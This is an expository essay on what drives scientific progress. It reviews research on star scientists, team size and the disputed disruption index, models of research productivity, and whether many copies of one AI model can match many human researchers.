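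In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed behind and separated the effects of losing coauthors, colleagues at the same institution and competitors in the same speciality. People whose high-quality coauthors had emigrated became less productive, while people whose competitors had left tended to benefit. Similarly, when a star in the American life sciences died, collaborators published less and others published more. The agreement is some evidence that the pattern is general, because mathematicians need far less equipment and staff than biologists do.

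### Productive stars and helpful ones

Two scientists with the same publication record may differ greatly in how much they help others. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) measured helpfulness by how often immunologists thanked a colleague in their papers, then followed the coauthors of 149 scientists who had died.

After a helpful scientist died, coauthors published as many papers as before, but of lower quality. The death of a highly productive scientist who hadn't been helpful made no clear difference to coauthors. The loss was greater when the scientist had given advice and criticism than when they had provided materials or technical help. *Stars in Their Constellations* (Mindruta, Bercovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the quality of coauthors' output fell 14% to 16% more after the death of one of Oettl's stars than after the death of another scientist.

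The 8% fall in *Superstar Extinction* may therefore average large losses after the deaths of helpful stars with small losses after the deaths of others. Using citations alone to decide whom to keep could also be a mistake. A mathematician who proves few theorems but finds errors in everyone else's proofs may be harder to replace than a colleague with twice as many papers.

### Is the star harder to replace than the team?

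Studies of deaths and departures measure what others lose without the star, but not what the star would lose without them. This can give the star too much credit. Suppose a star and her team produce results worth 10 together. If she left, the team could find another leader and produce 3, and if the team left, she could find another team and also produce 3. Either departure would reduce the value of the results by 7, but the star and the team can't each have contributed 7 of the original 10.

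Mindruta and colleagues tried to estimate both contributions at an American university with a leading medical school. They used all 555 inventions that research teams reported to the university between 1988 and 1999. These reports are legal documents, so they are less likely than papers to name somebody as a favour. Thirty team leaders counted as stars because they were in the top 5% of the sample for recent citations, allowing for differences between broad fields. They led 105 of the 555 collaborations.

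The calculation had four steps:

1. They worked out what makes a good match from who chose to work with whom. They assumed that if two leaders swapped teams, the combined value of the two collaborations would fall. They then looked for the formula that agreed with this assumption as often as possible. In the best formula, a collaboration was worth more if the leader and team had similar but not identical expertise, if both were highly cited, and if a highly cited leader's team members had worked together before.
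2. They removed one star from the pool of people working in the same field and year, and paired the remaining leaders and teams in the best possible way. The resulting fall in the total value of all the pairs was the most that the star could have contributed.
3. They put the star back and did the same for the star's team.
4. They subtracted the team's maximum from the value of the collaboration to get the star's minimum, and the star's maximum to get the team's minimum.

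A star was dominant if the star's minimum contribution was higher than the team's maximum. Suppose a collaboration is worth 10, and its value would fall by 9 without the star and by 4 without the team. The star contributed between 6 and 9 and the team between 1 and 4, so the star is dominant. If the losses are 8 and 7 instead, the ranges are 3 to 8 and 2 to 7, which overlap, so neither is dominant.

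The star was dominant in 15 of the 105 collaborations (14.3%) and the team in 10 (9.5%). Neither was dominant in the other 80, where the ranges for their contributions overlapped. This overlap means only that the method can't determine who contributed more. The ranges averaged 2.1 to 9.6 for the star and 1.1 to 5.0 for the team, so wide that many would overlap even if the star had usually contributed more. Mindruta and colleagues nevertheless interpret the 80 as cases in which the star and the team contributed equally.

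The loss from bringing in the best available replacement is easier to interpret. Replacing a star with another leader lowered the estimated value of the collaboration by 40% on average, or by 23% if the team had been dominant. Replacing a leader who wasn't a star usually lowered it by 27%, so stars were harder to replace than other leaders. But replacing a star's team lowered it by 34%, or by 20% if the star had been dominant, so the teams were often nearly as hard to replace as the stars.

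Only one of the 15 dominant stars was in a collaboration ranked in the top third by estimated value, and nine were in the bottom third. In this model, a star is dominant when the team is easy to replace, and the best collaborations usually combined a rare leader with a rare team. In *Is scientific discovery driven by great individuals or by great teams?*, a magazine-style account of the research, Mindruta (2024) advises universities that recruit a star to help the team move too.

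All these values are estimated from people's choices of partner, and they predict commercial success only weakly. Companies licensed 48% of the inventions in the top fifth by estimated value and 28% of those in the bottom fifth. The replacements also had to come from the same university. A star whom nobody there could replace might have had ten equals elsewhere in the country, and the university could have hired one of them.

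### The missing discoveries

In her essay *Lost voices* (2015), the neuroscientist Eve Marder points out that when scientists die early, we also lose the science they would have done. Studies of deaths and departures can't measure this loss. Suppose one of the 112 stars in *Superstar Extinction* had been two years from finding a treatment that nobody else would find for another twenty. Her collaborators' output would have fallen just as much if she had been about to run out of ideas. Independent discoveries of the same thing can show that other people were close to it, but only for discoveries that somebody eventually made.

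Publication counts would barely reflect such a loss. Azoulay and colleagues write that they cannot think of an experiment that would show everything a star scientist contributed.

Most of these studies also looked at the loss of one star from a field that still had many others, some of whom could take over part of the star's work. A field that lost all its leading scientists at once might do much worse, as the German departments that lost their most eminent members did. None of the studies tested how many ordinary researchers it would take to make up for the loss. The closest evidence comes from the newcomers who entered a field after its star died, but they chose to enter, and many of their papers became highly cited. The same number of median researchers, assigned to the topic by a funder, might not have done as well.

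## Does a team work at the level of its best member?

In 1955 the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors, and by 2000 it had 3.5. Exceptional scientists now usually work with other people, many of them less able. The team's work might be as good as its best member could produce, or its weakest member might limit it.

### Why research moved into teams

Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published these figures in 2007, after examining 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The cost of equipment can't fully explain the change, because teams also became common in fields that need little equipment. In mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%.

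Team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the early years, the most cited papers were more likely to have a single author. By the end of the period, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

The advantage looks smaller when divided among the authors. In the 1990s, a paper with two authors received 1.74 times as many citations as a solo paper. Two people who each wrote one paper alone would together have received slightly more, so working as a pair would have raised their total only if they wrote at least 15% more papers together than each would have written alone. A funder who wants one outstanding paper would still prefer the pair.

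Jones attributes the growth of teams to the burden of knowledge, the need to learn what others have discovered before adding to it. As knowledge accumulates, scientists must either study for longer or specialize more narrowly, and specialists need colleagues who know the rest. Some of the growth in teams may therefore only make up for what each person no longer knows. Risha, Lin and colleagues, in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, compare this to gathering a blacksmith, a mason and a carpenter to match Leonardo da Vinci.

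### Closer to the stronger member or the weaker?

In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how the abilities of individual authors combine in a joint paper. Their method has four parts:

1. Measure the impact of each paper by its citations.
2. Give every person an unknown value that stays the same in all their papers, and every team size an unknown multiplier.
3. Predict a paper's impact by taking a kind of average of its authors' values and multiplying it by the figure for that team size.
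4. Find the values, the multipliers and the kind of average that best fit the actual citations.

This can work because researchers change coauthors. If Ana's papers with Ben get few citations and her papers with Carla get many, Ben probably has a lower value than Carla.

The average is a generalised mean, which for two people with values a and b is ((aᵗ + bᵗ)/2)^(1/t). If t is 1, this is the ordinary average. As t rises, the result moves towards the stronger member's value, and as t falls, it moves towards the weaker member's. The table shows the result when a strong scientist with a value of 10 works with an average one with a value of 1, and how it changes if either scientist's value doubles.

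| Type of mean | Values 10 and 1 | Values 20 and 1 | Values 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member only (t very large) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Arithmetic (t = 1) | 5.5 | 10.5 | 6 |
| Geometric (t close to 0) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmonic (t = −1) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Weakest member only (t very negative) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), a team's impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' individual values. If a strong scientist valued at 10 works with an average one valued at 1, doubling the strong scientist's value would raise the team's impact by only 5%, while doubling the average scientist's would raise it by 83%. Adding eight more average scientists would lower the harmonic mean from 1.8 to 1.1.

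The multiplier for team size can make up for some of this. If it is 1.5 for pairs, two scientists with values of 10 would write papers with an impact of 15, which neither could reach alone. But the strong scientist and the average one would reach only 2.7, while the strong scientist could reach 10 alone. With this multiplier, the strong scientist gains only from a partner with a value above 5.

The index that Ahmadpoor and Jones built this way was better than existing measures at predicting the success of papers left out of the calculation and at picking out members of the US National Academy of Sciences. Even so, a weak coauthor may not be why a paper does badly. A professor might save her best ideas for projects with strong colleagues and give her students safer, less important ones. Her papers with students would then get fewer citations even if the students worked perfectly. Teams also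 tend to form among people of similar impact, so very unequal teams may be unusual in other ways.

### Chains of necessary steps

The economics blog Marginal Revolution interprets the finding as a case of the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, each worker does one task and the chances of doing each task well multiply, as with the components of the space telescope described earlier. An employer can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones at the same task.

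Suppose an experiment has ten necessary steps, each done by a different researcher. Ordinary researchers get a step right 90% of the time and exceptional ones 99%. A team of ten ordinary researchers then succeeds in 35% of its experiments, and a team of ten exceptional ones in 90%. An eleventh ordinary researcher doesn't help. If the newcomer takes on an extra step, the chance of success falls to 31%, and if the newcomer shares an existing step, that step is still only 90% reliable.

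The ordinary researchers can instead form several teams that each attempt the whole experiment. How many teams they need depends heavily on how many steps the experiment has.

| Steps | Chance of success for an ordinary team | Chance of success for an exceptional team | Ordinary teams needed to match one exceptional team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 2 |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 6 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 180 |
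| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 17,000 |

These figures assume that the teams fail independently and that somebody can recognise a successful experiment. If people can also check each step as it is completed, two ordinary researchers per step match one exceptional researcher, however long the chain is. Duplicate teams made up for less reliable ones on the telescope in the same way. But some mistakes show up only at the end. A biologist whose cells were contaminated in the first week may find out a year later, when the final result makes no sense.

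The O-ring model also explains why strong researchers work together. Replacing one ordinary researcher with an exceptional one raises the ten-step experiment's chance of success by 3 percentage points if the other nine are ordinary, and by 8 if they are exceptional. A laboratory that already has exceptional staff can therefore afford to pay more for another exceptional researcher. This fits the finding that researchers team up with others of similar impact, although people may also prefer colleagues like themselves.

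In Kremer's O-ring model, doubling any member's chance of success doubles the team's. Under the harmonic mean, the team gains far more when its weaker member improves than when its stronger one does, so citations seem to depend even more on weak members than the O-ring model implies.

### Are small teams more original?

Citations may also be the wrong measure, because a paper can collect thousands of them by improving on an established idea. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, used a measure meant to distinguish such work from papers that take a field in a new direction. The disruption index looks at what later papers cite. If they cite a paper without citing its references, they are treating it as a new starting point. If they cite it together with its references, they are treating it as a continuation of earlier work. The formula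 is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 is the most disruptive possible, and −1 the least.

Suppose six later papers cite a paper but not its only reference, two cite both, and two cite only the reference. The paper's score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If two cited only the paper and six cited both, it would still have eight citations, but its score would be −0.4.

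Wu and colleagues compare two physics papers that received similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of how systems such as sandpiles organise themselves, and it scores 0.86, in the top 1%. The other reported a Nobel-winning experiment that created a state of matter predicted by Bose and Einstein. It scores −0.58, because later authors who cite it nearly always cite the original predictions too.

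Wu and colleagues applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. They found that disruption fell with every added team member. Of single-author papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by ten authors. But ten-person teams were 50% more likely than expected to write a paper in the top 5% for citations.

The pattern remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for topic and year, so differences between the people who choose to work in small teams don't fully explain it. It held in 90% of disciplines, with engineering and computer science as the main exceptions. Small teams also built on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

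If these results are right, a foundation that wants a new direction in mathematics might do better to fund ten people separately than as a team. But critics argue that the index mostly measures something else.

### The dispute over reference lists

Suppose the paper that scored 0.4 also cited a famous study. Ninety other papers cite that study but cite neither the paper nor its first reference, and the eight papers that cite the paper don't cite the study. Then k rises from 2 to 92 and the score falls to 0.04, although nobody's use of the paper has changed.

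Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argued that growing reference lists have pushed scores towards zero in this way. The average list in the journal *Nature* grew from 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020. The bias also affects comparisons between teams, because larger teams cite more references. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, with two authors and six references, scored 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome, with over 200 authors and 452 references, scored −0.017. This difference may be weak evidence of which paper was more original.

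Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) tested this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, using 18,644 articles from the journal *PNAS*. About an eighth of them appeared in *PNAS Plus*, a longer, online-only format. These articles had 57 references on average, compared with 41 for the rest, but were otherwise very similar. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

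In the same study, Petersen and colleagues examined 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. After adjusting for references and citations, they found that disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations from teams of 2 to teams of 25. They also criticised Wu and colleagues for reporting percentiles. Nearly all papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others.

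Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years, which is too short for the slower work of small teams. Using the same statistical model, they too found that team size had a positive effect after five years, but a negative one after ten years or more. A check on 676,831 papers from 2005 gave nearly the same result, so differences between older and newer papers can't explain the change.

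Missing data can distort the index too. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 once anybody cites it, because j and k are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, showed that such papers had a large effect on a well-known 2023 finding that science has become less disruptive since 1945. A fault in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the published charts. Holst and colleagues inspected 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have references. Since older papers usually have fewer authors, the same errors could make small teams look more disruptive than they are.

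Park, Leahey and Funk defended their 2023 finding in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They removed every paper without references and still found that average disruption fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that 20% of the items they could match in their critics' main dataset weren't research. The dataset included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, none of which had references. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues inspected, 48 were also in the database used for the original study, and that database had recorded references for 45 of them. Missing references therefore probably don't explain the whole decline. However, removing papers with no references doesn't correct for the growing length of the other papers' reference lists, and Petersen and colleagues' objection to percentiles applies here too.

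*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) reported the opposite of Wu and colleagues' result. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those in solo authors' papers. Disruption then rose with team size, even when they counted citations for 30 years or with no time limit. This is a problem for Lin and colleagues' explanation, because a short citation period can't have produced the result.

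The deletion could overcorrect, though. An author with room for only ten references would keep the most important ones. Deleting 30 of 40 at random will usually remove some of these, so later papers that cite them will seem to have ignored the earlier work. Huang and Xie accept that the test doesn't isolate the effect of longer reference lists.

They therefore proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. In the example above, the score is 0.4 against the first reference and 0.08 against the famous study, for an average of 0.24 instead of 0.04. By this index, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. It was also better than the old one at distinguishing prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones. But Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar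 papers, so an index that favoured large teams for any reason would tend to do well on this test.

The evidence does not justify splitting large teams or merging small ones, because the original finding favoring small teams is now uncertain and its reversal is recent.

### When one person knows several fields

Jones's account implies that a team of specialists can replace a scientist with broad knowledge. The team may fail, however, if its members can't see how their knowledge fits together. If proving the foundation's conjecture requires a result from geometry and a technique from number theory, a geometer and a number theorist might each know half of the proof without realising it. Someone who knows both subjects is more likely to notice that the result and the technique can be combined.

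Risha and colleagues examined about 2.8 million scientists who had published at least three papers. They sorted papers into 292 fields and called a scientist a specialist if at least half of their papers were in one field, and a generalist otherwise. The share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. Among scientists with enough papers to follow over time, 77% stayed in the same category throughout their careers.

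They then compared interdisciplinary teams of only generalists with interdisciplinary teams of only specialists. The generalist teams were 31% more likely to write a paper in the top 5% for disruption, after adjusting for team size, year and the members' experience. If 5% of the specialist teams' papers reached that level, about 6.5% of the generalist teams' papers would. Generalist teams also cited more unusual combinations of journals, and this difference grew as teams covered more fields.

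The classification is crude, since someone with three papers in three fields counts as a generalist. Risha and colleagues also didn't adjust for the length of reference lists, so the disruption result has the same weakness as the result for small teams. People who succeed in several fields may be more able than those who stay in one, in which case hiring less able generalists wouldn't produce the same advantage.

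## How much faster does a field move with more researchers?

A team can stall because nobody on it has the right combination of skills, but a field with thousands of researchers will usually include someone who does. Still, doubling the number of researchers may not double the field's progress, because the newcomers may repeat one another's work or find that others have already solved the easier problems. Economists describe both effects with one equation.

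### The research equation

The standard version comes from Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. (He is not the Benjamin Jones who studied teams.) In its simplest form,

rate of progress = θ × R^λ × A^φ

where R is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge and θ is a constant.

The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how much faster a field moves when more people work in it at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much, for example because several of them race for the same patent. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

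| Researchers, as a multiple of today's number | Speed if λ = 1 | Speed if λ = 0.75 | Speed if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 16 |

A low λ makes an exceptional scientist harder to replace. Suppose a field has 1,000 ordinary researchers, and an exceptional scientist would add as much progress as ten of them make on average. If λ is 1, ten more ordinary researchers would match her. If λ is 0.75, it would take 13, and if λ is 0.4, it would take 25, because each newcomer partly duplicates what the others are doing.

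The other exponent, φ, describes how past discoveries affect the next one. When φ is positive, knowledge makes further discoveries easier, as calculus did for physics. If φ is 0.5, a field with four times as much knowledge moves twice as fast with the same number of people. When φ is negative, discoveries get harder as the field uses up the easy ones. If φ is −1, doubling the field's knowledge halves its speed.

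Suppose a field has 100 units of knowledge and adds one a year, and then the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and stays there. With λ at 0.75, the field immediately starts adding 32 units a year. If φ is 0, it keeps adding 32 a year, but if φ is −1, it adds only about 12 a year after a decade. Even when φ is 0, the percentage growth rate falls from 32% back to 1% in about a century, because the field is adding the same 32 units to a much larger stock.

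Many economists had used models that in effect set φ to 1, so a larger research force would permanently raise the percentage growth rate. Jones argued that the records of industrialized countries contradicted this prediction. If φ is below 1, steady percentage growth requires a research force that keeps growing. The long-run growth rate is then λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the research force. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0, a research force that grows 4% a year produces 3% annual growth in knowledge.

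### Research as a search for something better

The equation doesn't explain why discoveries get harder. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, offered an explanation while studying why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades in which research employment rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw possible production techniques from a distribution of efficiency, and a technique is a breakthrough only if it beats the best one so far.

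After K independent draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever distribution they come from. For example, if the climate isn't changing, each of the last 1,000 days is equally likely to have been the hottest, so today has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a record. Once researchers have tried six times as many techniques, they need six times as many new attempts for each breakthrough. Breakthroughs per researcher therefore fall in Kortum's model even if all researchers are equally able.

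The upper tail of the distribution determines how large each improvement is. Under a power law with α = 2, doubling the total number of draws raises the best result by about 41%, however good it already is. Under an exponential distribution, doubling the draws adds about 0.7 times the mean, which is a 7% improvement when the best result is ten times the mean and 3.5% when it is twenty times the mean. Kortum concluded that if research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, only some distributions produce steady productivity growth, and that a power law is one of them.

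His power-law model is a special case of the research equation. If each researcher makes one independent draw a year, the best result improves at a rate proportional to R × A^(1 − α), so λ is 1 and φ is 1 − α. If α is 2, φ is −1. Researchers in this model don't get in one another's way, but the field still slows down unless it keeps adding people.

### Combining old ideas

A power law is a strong assumption, and Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, tried to do without it. He started from the view that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press.

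The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of growth on this idea in 1998. In his model, the number of possible combinations grows so quickly that it soon stops being a constraint, and people's capacity to work through them limits growth instead. Many combinations will be useless. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most are probably "like chicken ice cream".

Jones treats each combination as a recipe that includes or omits each of N ingredients, which gives 2ᴺ recipes. The quality of each recipe is an independent draw, and people use only the best one. If quality follows an exponential distribution, 10 ingredients make about a thousand recipes, and the best averages 7.5 times the mean quality. With 20 ingredients, there are about a million recipes and the best averages 14.4 times the mean. With 40, there are about a trillion and it averages 28.3 times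 the mean. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, even though very good recipes are much rarer under an exponential distribution than under a power law.

| Distribution of quality | Growth of the best recipe if the number of ingredients grows 2% a year |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 2% a year |
| Normal | 1% a year |
| Log-normal | faster every year |
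| Gompertz (a much thinner tail, used to model human lifespans) | slows towards zero |

So Jones's model can produce steady growth without a power law, but not from every distribution. The number of ingredients researchers have explored follows the research equation, with the same λ and φ, so steady growth still requires a growing number of researchers.

The model assumes that when those researchers add a 31st ingredient, they learn the quality of about a billion new recipes. This is plausible only if they can rule out most combinations without trying them, as a cook can with chicken ice cream. The recipes' qualities are also unlikely to be independent, since if chicken ice cream tastes bad, beef ice cream probably does too.

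The two models predict different trends in the number of valuable new ideas. In Kortum's, this number stays constant as the research force grows, because each success is a large proportional improvement. In Jones's, the improvements are small and their number has to keep rising. Jones finds that the numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen greatly, which he takes as support for his model. This evidence is fairly weak, because researchers can split their work into more papers and companies can patent smaller inventions.

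### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured industries' research productivity, which they defined as the percentage growth rate of some useful quantity, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly skilled workers. If that wage is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs 50 people and spends the rest on equipment.

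Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many effective researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year.

Bloom and colleagues compared yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with research spending on those crops. Yields kept rising, but research effort rose much faster, so research productivity for seeds fell by about 5% a year, a rate that halves it every 14 years. They found a similar decline in medicine when they compared reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease with the number of publications and clinical trials on those diseases. Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and also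 found a decline.

The fall in productivity does not show that the added researchers were worse than the original ones. If lower ability were the whole explanation for chips, and the original researchers had remained as productive as before, the 17 newcomers in every 18 researchers would have contributed nothing. Even if the newcomers were half as able as the original group, the difference in ability would explain less than a twofold fall in productivity.

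Duplication alone could explain more than that. With λ at 0.75, 18 times as many equally able researchers make only 8.7 times as much progress on equally hard problems. The rest of the fall could come from problems getting harder, as in Kortum's model. Cole and Meyer's study of physics departments also found no sign that larger intakes included a smaller share of people who produced cited work.

Bloom and colleagues also adjust their count of researchers for some differences in ability. A scientist who earns twice the average wage counts as two researchers, so hiring weaker people at lower salaries adds less to the count. But the adjustment is probably too small, because salaries vary much less than output, as Shockley noticed.

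### Is research productivity really falling?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of Bloom and colleagues' study, questions why we should expect a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1,000 to 2,000 adds a thousand, while doubling it from one billion to two billion adds a billion. Measured by transistors added, research productivity has risen enormously. The study's result is therefore about how many researchers it takes to sustain a percentage growth rate, and it doesn't show that each researcher adds less in absolute terms.

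Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers that year. In agriculture, research can raise productivity for many years after it is done. If results take 20 years to arrive and the research force grows 7% a year, today's progress comes from a research force about a quarter of its current size. A constant delay makes research productivity look too low, but it doesn't create a false decline as long as the research force grows steadily. It can distort the trend if that growth speeds up or slows down.

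Alston and Pardey also point out that knowledge can lose its value. A wheat variety that resists a disease becomes less useful when the disease evolves, so breeders have to keep working just to prevent yields from falling. Dividing yield growth by the number of breeders leaves out the losses they prevent.

Other critics accept that research productivity has declined but dispute the cause. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* rejects the view that good ideas have become harder to find. If scientists spent twice as much time on grant applications and safety paperwork, for example, productivity would fall even if ideas were as easy to find as before. A funder could reverse that kind of decline without hiring more researchers.

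### When a field gets crowded

In a very large field, a good new idea may also fail to get enough attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, give two reasons. Readers who can't keep up with new papers may judge each one by how it relates to famous work, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. New ideas may also crowd one another out, which they compare to sand falling onto a pile. When the grains fall slowly, one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none gets far.

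Chu and Evans tested this with 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014. They treated the 241 subjects in the Web of Science database as fields and measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

In larger fields, the ranking of the most cited papers changed less from year to year. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most cited papers and compared the ranking with the next year's. The correlation was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most cited 1% of papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just below them received about 17% fewer.

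Citations in electrical engineering became more concentrated as the field grew. When researchers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations and the least cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half slightly over 20%.

New papers in large fields were also less likely ever to reach the most cited 0.1%. Papers published in 1980 that did reach it typically took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. In a large field, a paper that doesn't become famous at once seems to have little chance of ever doing so. Goodenough's theory of magnetism, which experimenters took up about forty years after he published it, might have had worse prospects in such a field.

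Chu and Evans used the disruption index, which is above zero for a paper if later papers tend to cite it without also citing its references. The first two rows below are their estimates, and the last two are those estimates multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that score above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
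| Share with a score in the top 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number that score above zero | 490 | 2,700 | 13,000 |
| Number with a score in the top 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

Larger fields still published more disruptive papers in total. A field with 100 times as many papers had about 27 times as many that scored above zero and about seven times as many in the top 5%. These increases imply exponents of about 0.7 and 0.4, close to the two values of λ used earlier. The exponents aren't estimates of λ, however, because they are based on numbers of papers instead of researchers and on comparisons across different fields and years.

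The disruption index has the same weaknesses here as in studies of team size. Famous references pull a paper's score towards zero, which can keep it out of the top 5% but can't turn a positive score negative. Longer reference lists can affect both measures, so these figures also need a test like Huang and Xie's. The results on citation rankings don't depend on the index.

Fields also tend to grow as they age, so age could be the real cause. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans cannot rule this out, but they found that size still mattered after they accounted for time. Experienced scientists also cited famous papers more often when their field was publishing more, so a new generation can't fully explain the change.

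A field can keep advancing while its list of most cited papers stays the same. The most cited paper in molecular biology, which described a way of measuring protein in 1976, has ranked first every year since 1982. As Chu and Evans acknowledge, few people would say the field has stagnated since then. Progress may also happen in specialities much smaller than the 241 subjects. A subject with 100,000 papers a year might contain a hundred specialities with 1,000 each, and new ideas could spread quickly within every one.

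### Why λ is hard to measure

A funder considering hiring 100 times as many researchers needs to know λ, but can't work it out from a steady trend. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. For the percentage growth rate to stay constant, λ times 7% must equal (1 − φ) times 35%, and many pairs of λ and φ satisfy this condition.

| Assumed λ | φ that fits the history of chips | Immediate speed-up from 100 times more researchers |
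|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 32 times |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 6 times |

All three rows fit the trend equally well because λ/(1 − φ) is 5 in each. The less researchers duplicate one another's work, the more quickly ideas must be getting harder to find. But the immediate speed-up is about 16 times larger in the first row than in the last.

Separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of accumulated knowledge would take a sudden change in the number of researchers, before the stock of knowledge has had time to change. Ordinary changes in funding are a poor substitute. If governments put more money into a field because it has just become promising, its progress would have sped up anyway, and the estimate of λ will be too high. If they hire more people because a problem has proved difficult, the estimate will be too low.

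The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1991 was closer to such a test. Total output doesn't seem to have risen much, which would suggest a λ close to zero, but the newcomers partly displaced American mathematicians instead of adding to their number. λ may well be higher when a funder also pays for new posts, equipment and journals.

This uncertainty affects forecasts about AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that AI systems' cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

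Under the research equation, a field needs about 22 times as much research effort to move ten times as fast if λ is 0.75, and about 320 times as much if λ is 0.4. To sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find, research effort must also keep growing ten times as fast as it would have needed to at the old pace. If 5% growth a year was enough before, the field now needs about 63% a year, whatever λ is.

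## Are many copies of one AI model worth as much as many people?

Any forecast that adds AI systems' work to human research effort needs an assumption about how many people each running copy of a model is worth. A thousand copies of one model have all had the same training, unlike a thousand mathematicians, who were each educated differently.

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to text. If one copy has never learned a technique, none of them has, and they all tend to make the same mistakes. Their answers still differ because a language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word or part of a word at random, with some choices more likely than others. A thousand copies with the same instructions can therefore write a thousand different texts that contain only a few different ideas.

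Developers can make the copies differ more by giving them different instructions, documents or tools, or by making unlikely words more likely in their output. They can also train some copies further on different material, so the copies no longer have identical weights.

### How often do AI models repeat themselves?

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. They gave it the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. After they removed ideas whose text was too similar, only about 200 per topic, or 5%, were left. If repeats add nothing and quality follows a normal curve, the best of 200 ideas averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.6 for the best of 4,000 distinct ideas.

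The filter may have been too strict, though, because each new idea had to differ from every idea already kept. If a filter wrongly marks even 1% of pairs of different ideas as too similar, a new idea compared with 200 others has an 87% chance of being rejected as a repeat.

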